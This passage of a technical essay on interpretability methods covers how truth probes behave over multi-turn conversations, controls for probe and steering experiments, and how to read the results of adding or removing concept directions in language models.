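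The opposite-day reversal looks like a similar case, with the expected answer in place of the word "not", but the expected answer can't explain the later reversals as simply. Let $t$ be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let $r$ be +1 for the expected answer and −1 for the other, and suppose the score is $\alpha t + \beta r$. In an empty prompt $r = t$, and on opposite day $r = -t$. A direction that scores true answers higher in both cases must have $\alpha > |\beta|$, so it would also score them higher on the chakras questions. The retrained direction failed there. The expected-answer explanation therefore holds only if the model encodes "correct under the rules of this game" differently from "consistent with the role I have been playing". The retrained direction could then fail on the chakras questions because its training examples covered only the game.

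Some evidence suggests that a conversation does not simply overwrite the fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, decoded words from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and found that "false", "wrong" and similar words were unusually prominent when the prompt contained a false fact. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports that when a user changes a request, both the old and new versions can remain readable in the hidden states. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the encoding has changed. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly identified the truth of negated statements in a base model (one without the later training that makes it an assistant), while the model's own answers tended to rank false statements above true ones.

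The most direct counter-evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score statements that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. A system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, was enough for the model to adopt the identity in 100% of tests, but the probes' scores changed little. Prompting still had some effect. For all 15 figures, it raised the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed relative to those of falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

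Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own replies. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the results did not change significantly when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the statements into the model's turn. The disagreement may instead come from the conversation history, because the model makes such claims itself over several turns of the chakras conversation, while a system prompt only describes a character.

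In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe an encoding that moves to another direction. They computed the difference in mean activations between true and false statements twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel once true and false statements had formed separate clusters, then diverged in the middle layers and were almost opposite in the late ones. Linear classifiers could separate true from false statements under both instructions.

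A change in how the model encodes truth and a direction that encodes the expected answer would explain this reversal equally well. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so under the instruction to lie, every true statement led to the answer "false". A late-layer direction that encoded only the upcoming answer would therefore also reverse completely. The parallel directions in earlier layers are better evidence that the model still encodes whether the statement is true. Lampinen and colleagues found no such parallel phase in Gemma, where the reversal was present at nearly every layer from which they could read factuality reliably.

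The swings in the scripted argument are so rapid that the model's knowledge probably isn't changing each time the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and it seems the most likely of the three, but the margin alone isn't enough to confirm it.

### Refitting the direction at each turn

A researcher can test these explanations by training a new probe on hidden states from a late turn. If the training set contains only questions about chakras, the new probe will succeed even if the encoding has reversed, because a reversed direction is as easy to learn as the original. The set should therefore also include questions that the model still answers correctly.

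If the encoding has reversed only for the chakras questions, no single direction can separate true from false answers on both kinds of question, just as none could separate black pieces from white ones in the Othello model. In that case, the explanations predict different results on held-out questions.

| Explanation | New direction at the late turn | The same direction in an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
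| The encoding of the fact changed | Fails on some of the questions | No working direction to test |
| The old direction tracked the expected answer | Separates both kinds of question | Still works |
| The encoding moved to another direction | Separates both kinds of question | Fails |

A failure at the late turn is the hardest result to interpret. The probe may have had too few questions, or the answer token may never have carried the fact separately from the expected answer. The second explanation is less likely for Gemma, because the retrained direction did separate the two on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues trained their direction only on empty and opposite-day prompts, so their results don't show which row applies to the chakras conversation.

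Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, did fit a direction at every turn, but for a different concept. They gave two copies of a model opposing views on a subjective choice and let them discuss it for ten rounds. Each copy ended every reply by choosing option A or B. For each turn, the researchers trained a classifier on the hidden state at that choice to predict whether the choice agreed with the other copy's previous reply. They then computed the cosines between the directions from different turns.

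In all three models, the direction for each turn was most similar to the directions for neighbouring turns, and directions from later turns were more alike than those from early turns. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the direction shifts systematically with turn number and does not just vary at random. If so, a direction built at turn 1 could give misleading cosines at turn 9 even if the direction has not reversed.

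Estimation noise could account for some of this pattern. They included a turn if it had at least five examples of each label, and one model had too few disagreements to continue after turn 4. Suppose that hidden states have 100 independent dimensions of equal variance and that the true gap between the labels, $\delta$, is 4 standard deviations. The expected cosine between two independent difference-in-means estimates of the same direction, from $n$ examples per label, is roughly

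$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2d/n} .$$

With $d = 100$, this is 0.29 for five examples per label and 0.89 for 100. So a cosine of 0.29 between two turns would not be evidence of change if each turn had only five examples per label. Shared conversations might make neighbouring turns more similar, which random noise alone would not do. The examples for turns 3 and 4 come from the same conversations, so the quirks of those conversations affect both directions. Fitting turn 3 on one half of the conversations and turn 4 on the other half would remove this overlap. Fitting two directions at turn 3, one on each half, would show how high a cosine to expect when nothing has changed.

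For their main analysis, Simhi and colleagues trained one direction on all turns together, with equal numbers of agreements and disagreements at each turn. Agreement becomes more common as discussions go on, so without this balancing the direction would partly separate late turns from early ones. Even with this pooled direction, projections could lag behind the stated choice. After one copy switched its stated choice to agreement, its projections took several turns to approach those of copies that had agreed from the start.

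### What else changes with the turn number

Scores could change later in a conversation because there is more preceding text, because that text is often on a different topic, or because the model has had more time to adopt a role. Extra turns can also affect performance by themselves. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that adding neutral clarification turns lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points on average across eight models, although neither the task nor the correct answer had changed.

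The content of the added text matters as well. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vector with a passage of context and the same vector without it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 22 degrees further than random character strings with the same number of words, and 13 degrees further than passages taken from other statements. But in Qwen3-4B, on a set of geographical claims, passages from other statements turned the vector 13 degrees further than the relevant ones. Without these controls, a reader could mistake any turning for a response to the meaning of the text.

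The first control is to ask the same questions at every turn. The researcher copies the conversation up to that turn, appends a question, records the hidden state and discards the copy, so no question enters the history. *BayesBench* (2026) uses this design to track models' judgements as a user reveals details of a social dispute. It also compares a live exchange with a version in which the model replies only "Noted.", which helps to separate the effect of the details from the effect of the model's own replies. Some of the questions should be unrelated to the conversation. If their scores also reverse, the reversal is not specific to the topic. Asking a question may itself shift the model's role slightly, and Lampinen and colleagues could not rule this out.

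Changing the history while keeping the questions fixed isolates the other causes.

| Possible cause | History to compare with the original |
|---|---|
| Length | Neutral text with the same number of tokens |
| Topic | The same material as a document or story |
| Role | The same conversation with the speakers' positions swapped |
| Order of events | The same exchanges in shuffled order |
| The model's own wording | A replayed conversation written by another model |

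None of these comparisons is perfect. Shuffling, for example, also makes a conversation less coherent. When Sturgeon and colleagues induced a persona through example answers about the persona's life, they used neutral facts of the same length and facts mixed from several personas as controls. Neither control reproduced the effect on the probe scores.

The researcher should then report the AUC separately for each turn and set of questions, without flipping values below 0.5 to above it. Averaging the AUC's distance from 0.5 over turns keeps reversals from cancelling out, but even a useless direction would score above zero by chance. With 20 independent true answers and 20 false ones per turn, its AUC would be about 0.07 away from 0.5 on average and would fall below 0.4 at 14% of turns. One reversed turn is therefore weak evidence unless the reversal recurs at the same point in many separate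 conversations, which would be hard to explain by chance.

Adding a direction to the hidden states may have different effects in different conversations, even if the direction works at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, and adding it in an empty prompt pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed the model towards "no" on the chakras questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed the model towards "yes" on the consciousness questions.

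## Whether the model uses the direction

The cosine test can't show whether later layers use a concept that a researcher can read from the hidden states. To test this, the researcher has to change the hidden states along the direction and check how the output changes.

### A readable direction the model ignores

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state, $a$, is 1 for polite texts and 0 for others, and later layers use it to choose a polite reply. Another coordinate, $b$, is 1 if the text opens with a greeting, and no later layer uses it. If 95% of polite texts and 5% of the others open with a greeting, the scores along $b$ form two peaks and have an AUC of 0.95 for politeness, even though changing $b$ has no effect on the reply.

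The difference in means between polite and other texts is (1, 0.9). Adding this vector makes replies more polite, but adding a vector of the same length along $a$ alone would have about a third more effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model uses every component of the direction.

In real models, few directions have no effect on the output, but some affect it much more than others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reacts to small pushes in different directions. By the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that influence the output had a median of 23 to 47, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions also varied with the context, so the direction of a concept that can be read from the activations can easily lie mostly outside them.

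### Adding and removing a direction

With $\hat v$ as the unit concept direction, the two basic interventions are

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v .$$

Adding the direction to the model's activations (steering) tests whether this is enough to change the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction.

Setting the projection to zero can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Suppose the shared mean gives every hidden state a projection of about 20, and politeness changes it by only 1. Setting it to zero then moves every hidden state by about 20 units, far outside its normal range. Replacing each projection with the average, about 20, erases the same information but moves the hidden states by only about 1 unit.

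If removing the direction has no effect, the model may have another source for the concept. Attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, can copy it again from earlier tokens, or the model may store it in more than one form. *Causality != Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that when a model learned a task from examples in the prompt, the heads that drove its behaviour were largely different from the heads that contained abstract concept representations.

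Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the removal to check that the concept is gone. Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two class averages equal, so no linear probe trained with a standard loss can do better than one that ignores the hidden state, at least on the texts used to compute the averages. Removing another direction may leave the concept readable, as in the example above, where removing $b$ leaves $a$ intact.

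### Controls for both interventions

A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so researchers need to compare the concept direction with random ones. Sadeghi and Becker did this for a direction that pushed three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions where the model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated, the direction raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while random directions raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

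The models answered some questions wrongly at first but correctly in at least one of five further attempts. The push corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these wrong answers, while the same control, random directions, corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections therefore don't show that the push helped the models recall facts.

Sadeghi and Becker matched the directions by their side effect on a set $N$ of neutral sentences, not by length:

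$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token probabilities before and after the push, and KL measures how much they differ. Random directions of equal length are often too weak a control. Shafran and Geva found that the output was about 90% more sensitive to differences in means than to random directions. For small pushes, KL grows with the square of this sensitivity, so a difference in means disturbs the output roughly 3.6 times as much as a random direction of the same length.

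Removing a random direction is an even weaker control. In 4,096 dimensions, it removes only 0.02% of an activation's squared length on average, so it will almost never harm the model's performance. A fairer control is to remove a direction for an unrelated concept that accounts for a similar share of the variance.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, showed why comparing against random directions isn't enough to test steering either. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a statement followed from a premise ("entailment") or contradicted it. The model nearly always answered "entailment", so it got every contradiction wrong. A steering vector applied only to contradictions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%, while random vectors of equal length had no effect.

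Yuan and Vlachos found evidence that the vector, which had seemed to repair the model's reasoning, instead made it favor the answer "contradiction". When they applied the vector to entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" in the output reproduced the vector's results. Adding the vector only at the final label had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none.

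The vector's effect at lower strengths is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but their table of strengths lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark from 0.25 to 1.0. If the table is correct, the vector does more than force one answer at those strengths. The collapse at 1.5, the strength they chose, still shows why researchers should test a vector on cases the model already handles correctly.

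Researchers should also measure fluency, accuracy on other tasks and unrelated behaviours after either intervention. *SteeringControl* (2025) reports that some combinations of steering method, model and target behaviour severely affected other behaviours.

### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

A 2023 evaluation compared directions for "utility", or how pleasant a situation is, in Llama-2-7b-chat. It used pairs of sentences in which one described a more pleasant situation than the other. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one hidden state from the other and checked whether the difference, projected onto the direction, had the correct sign. Logistic regression was right about 83% of the time and a simple "Love" minus "Hate" vector about 78%. Random directions reached around 60% in later layers, partly because the researchers had flipped every direction to point towards higher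 utility, so an accuracy of 60% was not evidence of a utility direction.

The researchers added the directions while the model continued 500 sentence openings, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. Most directions shifted the sentiment, especially in the middle layers, but the logistic regression direction was much less effective than the others in later layers. Removing it had no visible effect on how well a new classifier could predict utility from the activations. Of the directions tested, only the difference in means and the main axis of the differences between paired sentences removed much of the utility information when they were taken out. The removal test did not measure whether the model needed that information.

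Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap in newer models while holding the side effect constant. The best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, although it separated the classes much better. This is probably because a probe uses some coordinates only to cancel noise, and pushing those doesn't change the concept. But the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the gap depends on the concept.

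Some concepts can be read from a model's activations, but every attempt to steer the model with them has failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction for whether an answer was correct, including a probe's weights and a difference in means. Steering with each of the seven changed the output, but not as intended. The evaluations were small, so they are weak evidence that no direction would work.

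### Steering vectors and learned features

A vector that changes the output may not be the model's own encoding of the concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026) by breaking steering vectors down into features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from hidden states. If a vector encodes politeness, the learned feature for politeness should be one of its main components.

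Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 features for at most 0.4% of concepts, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The gradient-trained vectors, which had the strongest effect on behaviour, were nearly orthogonal to the matching features. Other vectors aligned with learned features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax.

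With 950 concepts, the test could detect matching features even if the vectors contained them quite rarely, though failure to beat chance doesn't prove that they never do. If the autoencoder has 16,384 features, 20 random features would include the matching one for about one of the 950 concepts. Six matches would be significant after correcting for 20 tests, and if the true rate were 1%, the test would find at least six about 90% of the time.

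The more serious objection is that learned features are not ground truth. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that steering vectors differ from the hidden states autoencoders are trained on, and can contain negative amounts of a feature, which autoencoders cannot represent. For example, a politeness vector might be a "polite" feature minus a "rude" one. The human descriptions used to find the matching feature may also be wrong. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) attributes this to models probably dividing the world into different concepts from ours.

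Calling two directions "nearly orthogonal" also requires a baseline. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.1 is almost five standard deviations above the average for random directions.

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) found a different result by looking at which learned features were active after steering, instead of breaking down the vector itself. In one example, the share of features related to "service" rose from 4.41% to 15.91%, although the text hardly changed. Shukla's result is therefore good evidence that successful steering doesn't identify a matching learned feature, but much weaker evidence that the model has no linear encoding of these concepts.

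### Why a vector works on some inputs and fails on others

The same steering vector can work on one input and fail on the next. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation. For a single input, let $v_d$ be the difference between a representation of an output that expresses the concept and one of the original output. They assume that it is a weighted sum of concept directions,

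$$v_d = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i ,$$

where the directions $a_i$ can overlap. This difference vector forms the axis of an imaginary cylinder around the input. A steering vector averaged over many texts will usually point somewhat away from this axis. Its sideways part helps to bring out the target concept in some sectors of the plane across the cylinder. In other sectors it strengthens competing concepts, which delays or suppresses the target.

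The axis alone doesn't determine which sectors are favourable. For instance, the difference vector (1, 1) could be the sum of one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or a single concept along the diagonal. This kind of ambiguity is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in two older models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Across pairs of inputs, the similarity between the difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity between the strengths the inputs needed.

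These results fit the hypothesis, but the near-zero correlation would also arise if success depended on anything else that the difference vector leaves out, or if the measured strengths were very noisy. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) draws the more cautious practical conclusion that effects are reliable on average but not in single cases.

An outcome that can't be predicted from the difference vector may still be predictable from the model's gradients. Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small push $v$, they show that this probability changes by approximately

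$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here $Jv$ is the resulting change in each token's logit, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have total probability $q$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 50% but only 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01%. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

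In tests on 50 concepts, steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept. Some reduction follows from the formula, but the experiment shows that the pattern also holds for steering of ordinary size. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts, and the cosines between these directions were mostly below 0.2.

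Shafran and Geva used these findings to build better steering vectors. They restricted linear probes to 128 directions with high capacity, which improved the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the weakness of ordinary probes in steering therefore came from directions that the model barely responds to.

The effect of pushing along a direction can also depend on the token. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of the same push at the final token. A researcher should therefore try several positions and contexts before concluding that a model ignores a direction.

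### Combining readout and intervention results

The table covers separation measured on new texts, and a "yes" for an intervention means that it had a larger effect than the controls.

| Cosines separate the classes | Adding changes the behaviour | Removing weakens the behaviour | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses something along the direction on similar inputs |
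| Yes | Yes | No | The direction can affect the output, but the model may normally use another route |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model needs something along the direction, but a further push doesn't help |
| Yes | No | No | The concept is readable, with no evidence of use |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The vector controls the output, but may only favour certain words |
| No | No | Yes | The model needs something along the direction, but probably not this concept |
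| No | No | No | Nothing supports this vector, though another may work |

Even three positive results don't establish that the direction encodes the intended concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions for correct answers often track the probability the model assigns to each answer. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer the model gave the higher probability. On new science questions, these probes still identified the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time.

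They also steered Gemma-3-4B-PT with a vector computed by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. Steering favoured whichever answer the model already considered more likely, even when that answer was wrong. This result comes from one small model and two datasets, so it may not apply to every correctness direction. But a researcher who tested only questions the model usually gets right would have seen both the readout and the steering succeed, and could have concluded that the direction encodes correctness when it actually encodes the model's own preference.
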